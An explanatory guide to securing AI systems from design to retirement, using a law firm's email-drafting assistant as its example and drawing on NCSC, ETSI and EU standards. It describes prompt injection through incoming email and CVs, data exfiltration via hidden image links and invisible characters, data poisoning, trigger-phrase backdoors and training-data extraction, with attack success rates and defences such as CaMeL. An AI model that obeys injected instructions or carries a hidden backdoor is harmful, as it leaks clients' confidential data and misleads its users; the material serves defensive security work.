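# Securing AI Systems from Design to Retirement, and the Case For and Against Closed AI Environments

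## What is there to secure in an AI system?

An AI system is a model together with the software, data, instructions, tools and permissions around it. The model gets most of the attention, but it is a large file of numbers that does nothing until other software loads it, feeds it text and acts on its output. Securing an AI system means protecting all these parts from people who want to steal from it, manipulate it or stop it working, from the time it is proposed until it is deleted. Many firms hope to reduce the problem by keeping their AI in a closed environment, where only their authorised users can reach the system. How much that helps depends on what there is to attack.

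### One request through a law firm's assistant

Suppose the technology staff at a firm of 300 lawyers have built an assistant around a model that an outside company trained. The assistant searches client files, reads incoming email and drafts replies. A property lawyer receives an email from a landlord's solicitor proposing new terms for a client's lease, and asks the assistant to check the terms against what the two sides agreed in March and draft a reply.

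The lawyer first logs in to a user account, which identifies who is asking and therefore which client files the assistant may open. The assistant's software then places the lawyer's words after a system prompt, which contains the firm's standing instructions on the assistant's tone and rules (for example, never to use one client's papers in another client's matter). In the next step, called retrieval, the software looks up documents relevant to the request, here the March correspondence and the draft lease, and adds them to the model's input along with the new email.

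All of this text goes to an inference server, the software that loads a model and answers requests. The model produces a draft. It can also call tools, functions that let it do things outside the conversation, such as running another search or saving a draft in the lawyer's mailbox. The firm therefore already has an agent, the field's term for a model that can act through tools, even if a lawyer still presses "send". The software also logs who asked what, which files it fetched, what the model answered and which tools it used.

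Monday's draft depended on two processes, training and inference. The outside company trained the model months earlier, using a program that ran huge amounts of text through it and repeatedly adjusted its weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, to reduce its errors. On Monday, the server performed inference, using those weights without changing them to compute an answer from the input. An attacker who interferes with training can change the model's behaviour for every customer who later uses it, while one who interferes at inference changes only the answers that depend on the affected input. That may still do serious harm if the input is a client's lease.

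### What an attacker could want

Security specialists sort harms by whether they affect confidentiality, integrity or availability. Confidentiality means that only authorised people can read something, integrity means that nobody has tampered with it, and availability means that it works when people need it. *Guidelines for secure AI system development*, published in November 2023 by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) with its US counterpart CISA and other agencies, sets much the same goals for AI. Systems should function as intended, be available when needed and not reveal sensitive data to unauthorised people.

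At the law firm, a stolen password is the simplest way in. An attacker who has one can read everything the lawyer could, and can use the assistant to search for the valuable parts. The system prompt is a less obvious target. An attacker who reads it learns which rules to work around, and one who changes it alters every answer the assistant gives, perhaps without anybody noticing.

Confidentiality is the main concern with the client files, but their integrity matters too. If someone slips a false letter into the file, recording a higher rent than the parties agreed in March, the model may draft a fluent, well-organised reply conceding the point. The danger with the tools is mostly in what they can do. A tool that can send email can also exfiltrate data, which means moving it out of a system without permission. Logs are easy to forget, but they hold copies of privileged questions and answers,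 and an intruder who can edit them can hide the intrusion. For this reason, the NCSC advises organisations to treat logs as sensitive data and protect them under all three headings.

The remaining thing to secure is the model itself. Whoever copies the weights has the model, which is a disaster for a company that spent heavily on training it. The loss is much smaller for the law firm, and there is none if the model is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download the weights and run them on their own machines. The firm still needs to know that nobody has altered its copy. It also needs the inference server to stay up, since an attacker who floods it with requests on the day of a court deadline does real damage, even without reading any documents.

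### Why ordinary software security is necessary but insufficient

Most of these components are conventional software and will fail in conventional ways. An unpatched inference server, for example, has the same weaknesses as any other unpatched server. *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems*, a draft European standard from CEN-CENELEC dated May 2026, does not cover conventional security but states that conventional security requirements still apply. Even the model file can be a conventional security risk. The NCSC advises treating a third-party model as untrusted code, because loading one can let an attacker run programs on the machine.

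Conventional security lacks an answer to the way models handle text. The best comparison is with an old attack on databases. Programs give databases commands in a language called SQL, and careless programmers used to paste whatever a website visitor typed straight into the command. A visitor who typed SQL into the "name" box could make the database execute it. Programmers solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command.

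In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the NCSC, David C argues that language models offer no such fix. A model receives the system prompt, the lawyer's request and the landlord's email as a single sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and predicts what comes next. Nothing inside the model separates commands from other text. Developers can label the email as untrusted or train the model to prioritize the firm's instructions. Both measures make an attack harder, but neither creates a boundary that always holds.

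David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a trusted program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges for them. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable" and recommends limiting the harm its confusion can do. David C writes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fully solve the problem, but does not prove that a full solution is impossible. For now, firms have to build their systems without a reliable boundary.

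A second difficulty is that people cannot tell how a model will behave by reading its code. In an ordinary program, a reviewer can find the line that decides who may open a file and check that it is right. A model's behaviour comes instead from weights set during training, and the code that runs those weights looks much the same whether or not the model is trustworthy. People therefore learn how a model behaves mainly by testing it, and a test covers only the inputs that somebody thought to try.

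The two difficulties together explain why a rule in the system prompt is a poor safeguard. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), a legal analysis, describes the instruction "do not delete files" as "a natural language suggestion that the model may or may not follow". This makes ordinary security more important. If an instruction cannot reliably prevent the model from deleting a file, the software around the model has to make deletion impossible.

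### Four attacks that recur

In prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in text the model reads, and the model follows them. David C gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI to approve the candidate. The attack is called indirect prompt injection when the attacker has no access to the system and leaves the text where the system will pick it up. The law firm is exposed to this every day because its assistant reads incoming email. Anyone who knows a lawyer's address can send the model instructions, perhaps asking it to include the client's highest acceptable rent in the reply.

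Data poisoning means planting harmful examples in the data that a model trains on. People usually discover poisoned data only after training, if they discover it at all, according to ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's three official standards bodies. The firm could receive an already poisoned model from the outside company, or poison the model itself by training it further on its own files without checking them. The false letter about the March rent, by contrast, does not change the model's weights, so the model no longer sees it once somebody removes it from the file store.

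A backdoor is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, such as an unusual phrase. Poisoned training data can create one, and so can somebody with access to the weights. A model with a backdoor might draft good letters for a year, then give weaker advice whenever a particular company's name appears. Ordinary testing is likely to miss the backdoor because the testers do not know the trigger.

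The NCSC describes model theft as direct or indirect. In direct theft, an attacker copies the weights. In indirect theft, the attacker sends the model many questions and uses the answers to reconstruct what it does. Attackers can also use questions to recover information about the data a model was trained on, which is called model inversion. If the law firm has trained a model on client papers, model inversion is a greater concern for it than indirect theft. If it has not, the weights do not contain its client files, and a thief has to get them some other way.

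### From four stages to a European standard

These attacks happen at different times. Poisoning happens before the lawyers receive the assistant, prompt injection happens while they use it, and a forgotten backup can leak years after they stop. Government guidance is therefore organized by the stages of a system's life.

Agencies from 18 countries put their names to the NCSC and CISA guidelines of November 2023, and contributors included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft. The guidelines divide AI security into secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. They barely cover retirement, and decommissioning appears in a parenthesis in a passage about engineering shortcuts.

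The UK government then turned the guidance into something more like a list of requirements. It consulted on its plan from May to August 2024, and 80% of respondents supported the plan. After the consultation, the government added a principle on the end of a system's life, which covers transferring models and training data to new owners and shutting systems down. The resulting *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) has 13 principles in five phases, and the government intended to take it to ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute.

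ETSI published a first version as a technical specification in April 2025. It adopted the full European standard, EN 304 223, on 8 December 2025, with the same 13 principles and five phases. The table lists the main duties in each phase and some typical threats. A "threat model" in the table is a written account of what is worth attacking, who might attack it and how.

| Phase and principles | Typical threats | Main duties |
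|---|---|---|
| Secure design (1–4) | Permissions wider than the task needs; unvetted suppliers; attacks that nobody foresaw | Train staff; write a threat model; grant only necessary permissions; allow for human oversight |
| Secure development (5–9) | Poisoned data; altered model files; stolen weights or training data | List and protect assets; separate development environments; check outside components; document data and prompts; test before release |
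| Secure deployment (10) | Misuse by staff who do not know the system's limits or where their data goes | Explain data use, limits and failure modes; help users during incidents |
| Secure maintenance (11–12) | Unpatched flaws; prompt injection in live use; sudden or gradual changes in behaviour | Supply updates; retest after major changes; keep and analyse logs |
| Secure end of life (13) | Forgotten copies of data, models and settings | Involve data custodians; delete securely |

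The boundaries between phases are rather arbitrary. ETSI's deployment phase contains only one principle, on communicating with users. ETSI puts infrastructure protection under development, whereas the 2023 guidelines put it under deployment. The UK government acknowledged that international frameworks define the AI lifecycle differently. The phases are not a strict timetable, so a firm following ETSI's standard still needs to protect its servers after development ends.

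ETSI also assigns its duties to roles. A developer is a business or individual that creates or adapts an AI model or system. A system operator is a business that deploys or maintains a model or system in its own infrastructure. A data custodian controls the permissions and integrity of the data the system needs to function, and sets the policies for using it. Lawyers who use the assistant are end-users, whom the others have to inform and protect.

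One organisation can hold several roles, as the law firm does. It is a system operator because it runs the assistant, and a data custodian because it controls the client files. The outside company that trained the model is a developer, but the firm very probably is too, since its own staff built the assistant around the model. A firm that thinks of itself as having bought an AI product can easily miss this role, but ETSI makes developers responsible for tasks such as recording how the system was put together.

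### What legal force the documents have

The 2023 guidelines are not binding. The UK code is voluntary, and its word "shall" marks a requirement only for organisations that have decided to follow it. EN 304 223 has a higher formal status, because national standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. But that deadline applied to the standards bodies and did not oblige a law firm in Paris or Tallinn to do anything.

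Following the standard also does not prove that a firm has complied with the EU's AI Act. Under EU law, a product that meets a "harmonised" standard is presumed to comply with the law, so an authority that thinks otherwise has to show it. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, this presumption applies only to harmonised standards that the Commission has cited in the EU's Official Journal. The catalogue entry for EVS's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), the Estonian adoption of EN 304 223, lists no related directive or regulation.

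The separate CEN-CENELEC draft is the standard meant to support the Act's cybersecurity rules. It is aimed at "high-risk" systems. It went out for formal comment in May 2026, and publication is forecast for January 2027. *AI Agents Under EU Law* notes that nobody has published an authoritative mapping between the two standards, so a company that meets one must work out for itself how far it meets the other.

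The high-risk rules are also late. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, mainly because the harmonised standards were not ready, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. Cooley's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, education, credit and law enforcement. An assistant that searches files and drafts letters for a private law firm does not obviously fall under any of them.

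Contracts may lead organisations to adopt security standards that legislation does not require. In the UK government's *Cyber Essentials impact evaluation* (2024), 35% of surveyed organisations certified under Cyber Essentials, a British scheme for ordinary computer security, said they first joined mainly because government contracts required it. A bank that hires the law firm could similarly ask it to meet EN 304 223. Checking compliance would have been difficult at first, because the method for assessing conformity was still in development in January 2026, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security* (2026).

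### Whether following them reduces incidents

When ETSI (2026) announced the standard, Scott Cadzow, chair of the committee behind it, said that organisations could have "full confidence" in AI systems that are secure by design. The standard, however, warns that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even after organisations apply its controls. No published study appears to have compared incidents at organisations that follow these AI security documents with those at organisations that do not.

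This is partly because the European standard is only a year old. There may also be few thorough adopters to study. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) drew on more than 20 leaders and experts and concluded that governments, AI companies and large enterprises have yet to put systematic security practices in place. Some of the authors disclose that they work for Irregular, a company that sells the kind of assessments the paper recommends, but the conclusion is still believable.

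Incident records are also poor. *A five-layer framework for AI governance* (2025) notes that the AI Incident Database relies on people sorting through media reports, and that there is no standard method for judging an incident's severity or cause. A law firm whose AI assistant leaks a client's file has good reason to keep the leak out of the news. Legal reporting duties may eventually help, but the EU duty described in *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) covers only serious incidents and only providers of high-risk systems.

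*Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) examined the wording of AI standards and identified 136 security concerns, including ambiguous specifications and weak provisions on third-party components. The findings are useful to people who draft standards, but they describe gaps in the text rather than actual incidents, and the audit predates EN 304 223 by ten months.

The closest thing to evidence on outcomes comes from Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme in which organisations apply five kinds of basic technical control. The UK government evaluation cites 2022 insurance data in which certified organisations made 80% fewer claims than uncertified ones with the same policy. The UK government's *Cyber Essentials scheme* overview now gives 92%. But organisations choose whether to join, and those that do seem to be more careful anyway. Certified organisations rated their concern about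 an attack at 5.8 out of 10, compared with 3.7 for those never certified, and said they would very likely have adopted the controls without the scheme.

Even allowing generously for that, the figures give the law firm a decent reason to carry out the conventional part of ETSI's list, such as controlling access and installing updates. They provide very little evidence about prompt injection or poisoned training data, which the five controls were never designed to stop. The case for following the standard against those attacks rests on an understanding of how they work, and nobody yet has numbers showing how much protection the standard gives.

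## What security decisions belong to the design stage?

At the design stage, the firm decides what its assistant will be able to read and do. These decisions limit the damage when a later safeguard fails, and they are hard to reverse once 300 lawyers depend on the tool. ETSI's standard requires an organisation to begin by documenting the problem it wants to solve, the security risks and its plan for reducing them. A firm that mainly wants faster first drafts may then find that it does not need an assistant that can send email.

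### A threat model for the law firm

The table summarizes the firm's threat model. Several controls consist of leaving a feature out, which is much easier before anyone relies on it.

| Asset | Attacker | Entry point | Worst outcome | Control chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A client's negotiating position | Opposing party, or someone posing as one | Hidden instructions in an incoming email | The client's highest acceptable rent reaches the landlord | The assistant cannot send anything; a lawyer reviews every draft |
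| A lawyer's mailbox | Fraudster | Hidden instructions in an incoming email | A client pays a fraudster, or a court notice disappears | No tools for sending, moving or deleting email |
| Other clients' files | Curious or disloyal employee | An ordinary question to the assistant | One client's plans reach the team acting for its rival | Searches use only the asking lawyer's access rights |
| Everything one lawyer can open | Thief with a stolen password | The lawyer's account | The thief copies hundreds of matters | A second login check; one matter per session; a cap on files fetched |
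| Accuracy of the files | Opposing party or insider | A false letter saved to the file | A reply concedes a rent that nobody agreed | Each fact in a draft links to its source and shows who supplied it |
| The system prompt | Insider or intruder | The settings page | Every draft gets slightly worse and nobody notices | Two people approve each change |
| The service itself | Extortionist | A flood of requests | No assistant on the day of a court deadline | Limits on requests; a way to work without it |

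Incoming email deserves the most attention because anyone can send it. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) analysed a similar email and calendar assistant, built on a large language model (LLM), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They consider an outsider who may want to steal data, send messages in the user's name or hide information by deleting it. They assume that the user has no reason to attack the assistant, because it can do only what the user could do anyway. At the law firm, that is true only if the assistant works with each lawyer's own access rights. If it searches using an account that can open every file, a trainee can get information from another team's matter by asking a well-worded question.

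ETSI recommends that threat models cover attacks specific to AI. One of these is membership inference, which means working out whether a particular document was in a model's training data. An attacker could use it to learn that two listed companies have drafted a merger agreement, which is confidential in itself. Developers must also manage the risk from functions that nobody needs. If the model can read images and the firm only needs text, leaving image input on gives attackers another place to hide instructions. New settings need the same scrutiny, so web search should go through a security review before an administrator switches it on. The firm also has to tell its lawyers about the threats it cannot remove.

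### Three conditions for data theft

An outsider can steal client data by email only if the assistant has access to private data, reads text that the outsider wrote, and can send data out. The programmer Simon Willison calls this combination the "lethal trifecta". It was present in EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract company data by sending an email.

An assistant that meets only two of these conditions is much safer. If it has private data and reads hostile text but cannot send data out, it may give a wrong answer, but the attacker never receives the client's papers. If it reads hostile text and can send messages but has no private data, it can produce spam but has little worth stealing. If it has private data and can send messages but reads only trusted text, no outsider can give it orders, although a stolen password or a mistake could still cause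 a leak.

Without the private data, the firm would lose most of the assistant's benefit. The assistant could no longer find what the two sides agreed in March. Lawyers would probably paste the correspondence in themselves, giving the assistant private data again.

Removing untrusted text is difficult. The firm could stop the assistant from reading new email, but lawyers would then have to summarise each message by hand. The firm's saved client files would still contain untrusted text, including letters from the other side, documents disclosed in litigation and attachments of uncertain origin.

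Removing the assistant's ability to send data disrupts lawyers' work the least. A lawyer has to press "send", which a careful lawyer would want to do anyway. The firm also has to block less obvious ways for data to leave. A web search sends its search terms to another company, and a draft can contain an image with client data in its web address, which goes to an attacker's server when the lawyer's screen loads the image. Lawyers would lose web research inside the assistant, so the firm might offer it in a separate session that cannot open client files.

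The draft can still leak confidential information, because the lawyer will send it to the person who may have written the hostile text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a manipulated assistant could encode sensitive information in a reply using invisible characters, which even a vigilant user might miss. Ordinary software can remove those characters, but the lawyer's review is still worth the time because a lawyer can recognize when a polite sentence gives away the client's position, which the software cannot do.

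### Least privilege and the confused deputy

Least privilege means giving each person, program or agent only the access its task needs. In May 2026, six national cyber agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which includes a hypothetical example of what can happen without least privilege. An organisation sets up an agent to approve purchases and write to suppliers. To save trouble, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents gradually come to rely on this agent's output. An attacker then breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments.

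An attacker who has no authority to approve a payment can trick an agent that does into approving it. This makes the agent a "confused deputy". The organisation takes longer to notice because its records show a trusted agent apparently doing its normal job.

The agencies recommend several design decisions that would have limited the damage. Each agent should have its own identity and only the permissions it needs to work. Software should check those permissions at every request, because a decision made at start-up may become outdated. Credentials for sensitive actions should expire when the job ends. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval.

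At the law firm, the assistant should never have more access than the lawyer using it, and the task should usually limit its access further. A partner may be able to open 400 matters, but a request about one lease needs only one of them. The assistant can receive permission to read that matter and save a draft, and lose both permissions when the request ends. If the landlord's email fools the model, the assistant cannot open the other 399 matters. The lease is still exposed because the assistant has to read it to do the job.

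*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent, software that enforces an agent's permissions. Progent checks every tool call against rules about which tools the agent may use and with what inputs. In simulated banking and office tasks, it cut the share of successful attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written specifically to get around it succeeded 2.6% of the time. But Progent also reduced the share of tasks the agent completed while under attack, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

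The researchers work for a company that builds agent-security tools, and they tested one small model with one hand-written adaptive attack. A law firm should not expect the same percentages. But the loss of useful work is a fair warning that lawyers will want to switch off rules that are too strict.

### Whether to keep agents away from sensitive work

The six agencies go further, saying that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Taken literally, this rules out the law firm's assistant, because nearly everything in a client file is confidential and much of it is legally privileged. The firm could still use an agent for tasks like booking meeting rooms.

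There is a good case for the advice, because models cannot reliably separate instructions from other text, and some harms, such as the disclosure of a client's negotiating position, cannot be reversed. The agencies also consider the standards and testing methods for agents immature. Until these improve, they want organisations to put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

The advice also does not define "low-risk" or "non-sensitive", or distinguish between an agent that reads a sensitive file and one that acts on it without supervision. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also recommend human approval for high-stakes actions, which would have little purpose if agents did only low-risk work, and they acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence.

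The advice makes most sense as a default, and a firm should depart from it only for particular actions and with written reasons. Reading one lease and drafting a letter is sensitive work, but a lawyer can discard a bad draft. If the assistant sends the letter, deletes email or moves client money, a mistake takes effect before anyone can catch it. The firm can reasonably allow drafting and refuse the other three actions. It might also keep the assistant away from some matters altogether, such as a hostile takeover, where a single leaked sentence could be worth millions.

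### Retrieval or fine-tuning on the firm's files

The firm also has to decide how to give the assistant the information in its files. It can use retrieval, or it can fine-tune the model, which means training it further on the firm's own documents. Fine-tuning on everything the firm has written is a bad idea when that includes confidential files, even though the model might pick up decades of the firm's experience.

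Search software can limit retrieval to the files each user has the right to open. When the property lawyer asks about the March terms, the software looks up which matters that lawyer may open and discards everything else before the model receives anything. The check is ordinary code that a reviewer can read and test. If the lawyer moves to another team, an administrator removes the right, and the next search returns nothing from the old matter.

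This works only if the search runs with the lawyer's access rights. The six agencies give the example of a calendar bot that can see everybody's meetings when it needs only those of the person asking. Similarly, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues conclude that giving a booking assistant exactly the user's access should not make it less useful, and stops a malicious user from reaching other people's data. This restriction does not stop prompt injection by outsiders. Retrieval also inherits any mistakes in the existing permissions. A good search tool will quickly find a folder that someone left open to the whole firm, even if nobody had noticed it for years.

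A fine-tuned model has no equivalent check. Training on all the files adjusts the same weights, so the lease is not stored in one place where an administrator could attach a permission to it. The server uses those weights to answer everybody. The firm could tell the model in the system prompt to keep one client's affairs from certain lawyers, but no software would enforce the instruction. A filter on the answers would have to recognise every paraphrase of every secret.

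Models can also reproduce their training text word for word. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of verbatim passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one training document. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Milad Nasr and colleagues spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT, a commercial chatbot, and recovered more than 10,000 verbatim passages.

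In these studies, researchers recovered only a tiny part of the huge general collections used to train the models. Their results do not show how much of a law firm's archive could be extracted from a model fine-tuned on it. But Carlini's group later found that models memorise more of a text when it appears repeatedly in the training data, and fine-tuning often uses the same documents several times. A firm also needs stronger protection than a probability that most of its secrets will stay hidden.

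ETSI requires data custodians to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. A model fine-tuned on all client files would be suitable only for people allowed to see all of those files, and a firm that separates the teams acting for rival clients may have no such person. The firm could train a separate model for each client and control access to each with ordinary software, but it would then have hundreds of models to update. Fine-tuning on blank templates and published articles is much easier to defend because every user may read them.

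### Designs that expect the model to be fooled

Permissions limit what a hostile instruction can reach. The firm can also design the assistant so that the instruction is less likely to trigger an action.

Training a model to resist such instructions helps, but an attacker can keep trying. In Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.5 on coding tasks, cited by Narisetty and colleagues, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt and 63.0% with a hundred. That model has since been superseded and newer ones may do better, but sending a law firm a hundred emails costs almost nothing. Ma, Li and colleagues found in *AutoDojo* (2026) that filters meant to recognise hostile text often look strong against a fixed list of attacks but fail once attackers adapt, and that some limits on what an agent can do hold up better.

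Beurer-Kellner and colleagues assume that hostile text will sometimes fool the model. Their guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text should be unable to trigger a harmful action. They describe six design patterns meant to prevent this, each of which makes the agent somewhat less flexible.

| Pattern | How it works | What it costs the law firm |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | It can open the lease for a lawyer but cannot read it or draft from it |
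| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of actions before reading any untrusted text | It cannot change course when a document reveals something unexpected |
| Map-reduce | A separate copy of the model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | It can find every lease with a break clause, but nuance is lost |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The planning model works without seeing what the documents contain |
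| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program in advance, which can include conditions and calls to other models | The program must anticipate every situation that matters |
| Context-minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | The answer may miss details of what the lawyer asked |

The researchers think that planning in advance would have few drawbacks for an email assistant. The steps in checking a lease and drafting a reply should rarely depend on what the landlord's solicitor has written. If those steps are fixed before the assistant reads the email, a hostile message cannot add one that opens another client's file. It can still influence the wording of the draft, so the firm also needs the lawyer's review.

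The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, lets a planning model use text without reading it. A second model reads an email from an outsider and can store an address from it under a label. The planning model can then send a message to that label. Ordinary software fills in the real address just before the message goes out, so the planning model never receives the outsider's words.

### How CaMeL separates control from data

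In 2025, Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced CaMeL, a working system built on these ideas. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that CaMeL combines the two-model design with labels that track where data came from. It would handle the lawyer's request about the lease as follows.

1. The lawyer asks for a comparison of the landlord's email with the March terms, and a draft reply. A "privileged" model receives this request and a description of the tools, but not the email or the client file.
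2. The privileged model writes a short program. It opens the email, finds the March correspondence, extracts the differences, composes a reply and saves it as a draft.
3. An interpreter, which is ordinary software that carries out a program's instructions, runs the program.
4. When the program needs something read, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model, which has no tools. The answer goes into the program without passing through the privileged model.
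5. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. Anything derived from that data carries the same restrictions, so a draft based on the client file inherits the file's label.
6. Before each tool call, a policy written in ordinary code examines the tool, the inputs and their labels, and allows or refuses the call. Where the policy would refuse, the system can ask the user to approve.

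In this design, control means which actions happen and in what order, and data means the contents those actions handle. Suppose the landlord's email contains an instruction to forward the whole file to a private address. The privileged model never reads that instruction, so the program contains no forwarding step and the attacker doesn't gain control.

The attacker can still corrupt the data. The email might cause the quarantined model to put the client's highest acceptable rent in the reply. The labels and policies are meant to prevent this by blocking text derived from the client file from going to the landlord's solicitor.

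Any useful reply from the law firm's assistant draws on the client's file and goes to the other side. Blocking every such reply would make the assistant useless, and allowing them all would give no protection, so the lawyer has to decide which ones to send. Narisetty and colleagues point out that people tire of approval requests, and that these requests bring back a human judgment that attackers can target. They regard tasks in which untrusted text must lead to a real action as the deepest unsolved problem with this approach.

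Rules about sequences of actions are also hard to express as policies. According to *CaMeLoT*, CaMeL's policies are local in time. The firm might want a rule that after the assistant opens a takeover file, nothing leaves the firm until a partner approves, but a policy that looks at a single tool call is poorly suited to enforcing it.

The choice of tools also matters. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. These agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. But a click has no fixed meaning that a policy can check, since the same click could log in or delete a file. In one attack, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement sent the agent to a malicious website without adding any step to its plan. The law firm would do better to give its assistant a tool that can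 only save drafts than to let it operate a lawyer's screen.

### What CaMeL achieves and what it costs

In the original results, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks on AgentDojo, a standard set of 97 simulated tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, as Narisetty and colleagues report. None of the attacks it was designed to stop succeeded. The models had to process nearly three times as much text, which raises the running cost, but a law firm would probably be willing to pay it.

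*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports less favorable results from a later test, which ran CaMeL three times on each of AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks with each of two models. With its policies off, CaMeL completed 32 of 48 runs with one model and 34 with the other. With the policies on, it completed 18 with each. Attacks succeeded in five of 622 completed attack runs without the policies and in none of 588 with them.

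In this test, separating the two models stopped most of the attacks, and adding policies to stop the few that remained roughly halved the agent's usefulness. The size of that loss is uncertain because Garby and colleagues developed a competing system and tested only a small set of tasks. The law firm also cannot dismiss the remaining attacks as rare, because they corrupt the contents of a permitted message, which a hostile landlord would try to do.

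Garby and colleagues also found gaps in CaMeL's labelling. For example, a program might start with a public note reading "limit above £50,000" and change it only if the client's limit is lower. If the limit is higher, the program skips that line and CaMeL never marks the note as secret, even though the unchanged note now reveals something about the limit. Such leaks are narrow and far less alarming than an assistant that obeys any email, but they mean a firm should not treat CaMeL's labels as a mathematical guarantee.

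Their own system does have machine-checked proofs, and it completed 31 to 36 of the 48 runs, depending on the model. Only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make whatever payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file. Labels help little against this kind of attack because the user has told the agent to follow the file's instructions.

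Open-ended work is a bigger obstacle. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) noted that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan, and they built 60 tasks that all do. On these, CaMeL let no attacks through but completed no tasks, while undefended agents completed more than half with three of the four main models tested. The researchers had told the agents not to ask users for confirmation, which a law firm would never do, but CaMeL failed mainly because its plan was fixed.

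The firm can avoid some of this difficulty by limiting what lawyers may ask the assistant to do. "Compare this email with the March terms and draft a reply" is easier to plan in advance than "Deal with whatever this email needs." Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeed much more often when the user lets the content determine the action. The firm could offer a menu of well-defined jobs with fixed plans, and send unusual requests to a version of the assistant that cannot use tools.

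Even a perfect version of CaMeL would not protect the firm from the false letter about the March rent. CaMeL controls actions, and its stated scope excludes attacks whose only effect is misleading text. The assistant could follow its plan, respect every permission and still save a well-written draft that concedes the wrong rent. To catch the mistake, the lawyer has to open the letter the draft cites and ask where it came from.

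## How are data, models and software protected during development?

A firm that builds its own AI system still gets most of it from outside, including the training data, the model file and the software that runs the model. Each of these can carry an attack into the firm before any lawyer uses the system. Suppose the law firm wants to replace the outside company's model with an open-weight model on its own servers. Its technology staff have found one that a small publisher fine-tuned for drafting letters and using tools. They have not seen the training data, they cannot tell what the model will do by looking at its weights, and they will need dozens of software packages from outside developers to run it.

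### How poisoned data changes a model

An attacker who can add examples to a model's training data can teach it an extra rule. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a small model trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. The attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" in front of some training questions and changes the answers so that they agree with the user. If someone then asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima unless the phrase comes before the question, in which case it answers Quito.

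Ordinary questions don't contain the phrase, so the model still gets about 88% of them right, as it did before the poisoning.

The attacker also has to get the examples into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two cheap ways to do this. Many image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the images from those addresses. One way is to buy a web domain on the list after it expires and put different images there. The researchers calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of the LAION-400M dataset, or about 40,000 images.

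Another attack targets datasets built from periodic copies of Wikipedia. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, but articles are copied in a predictable order, so an attacker can edit one just before it is copied. The false text then stays in the copy even after volunteers correct the page.

Dataset maintainers can defend against the first attack by publishing a cryptographic hash of each item, a short fingerprint that changes if the content changes. Six of the ten datasets in the study adopted such checks. But the checks also reject harmlessly resized images, and they don't catch content that was already malicious when the maintainer collected it. The researchers recommended defending against the Wikipedia attack by copying articles in random order, or by waiting long enough for volunteers to correct them.

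### Why 250 documents was a surprise

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. This made large models look safer, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to plant more poisoned text. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights.

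Half of the models received about 20 tokens of text per weight, a common rule for efficient training. The rest, which were all in the two smaller sizes, received half or twice that amount. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through this text. Each contained an ordinary passage, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A successfully poisoned model wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size.

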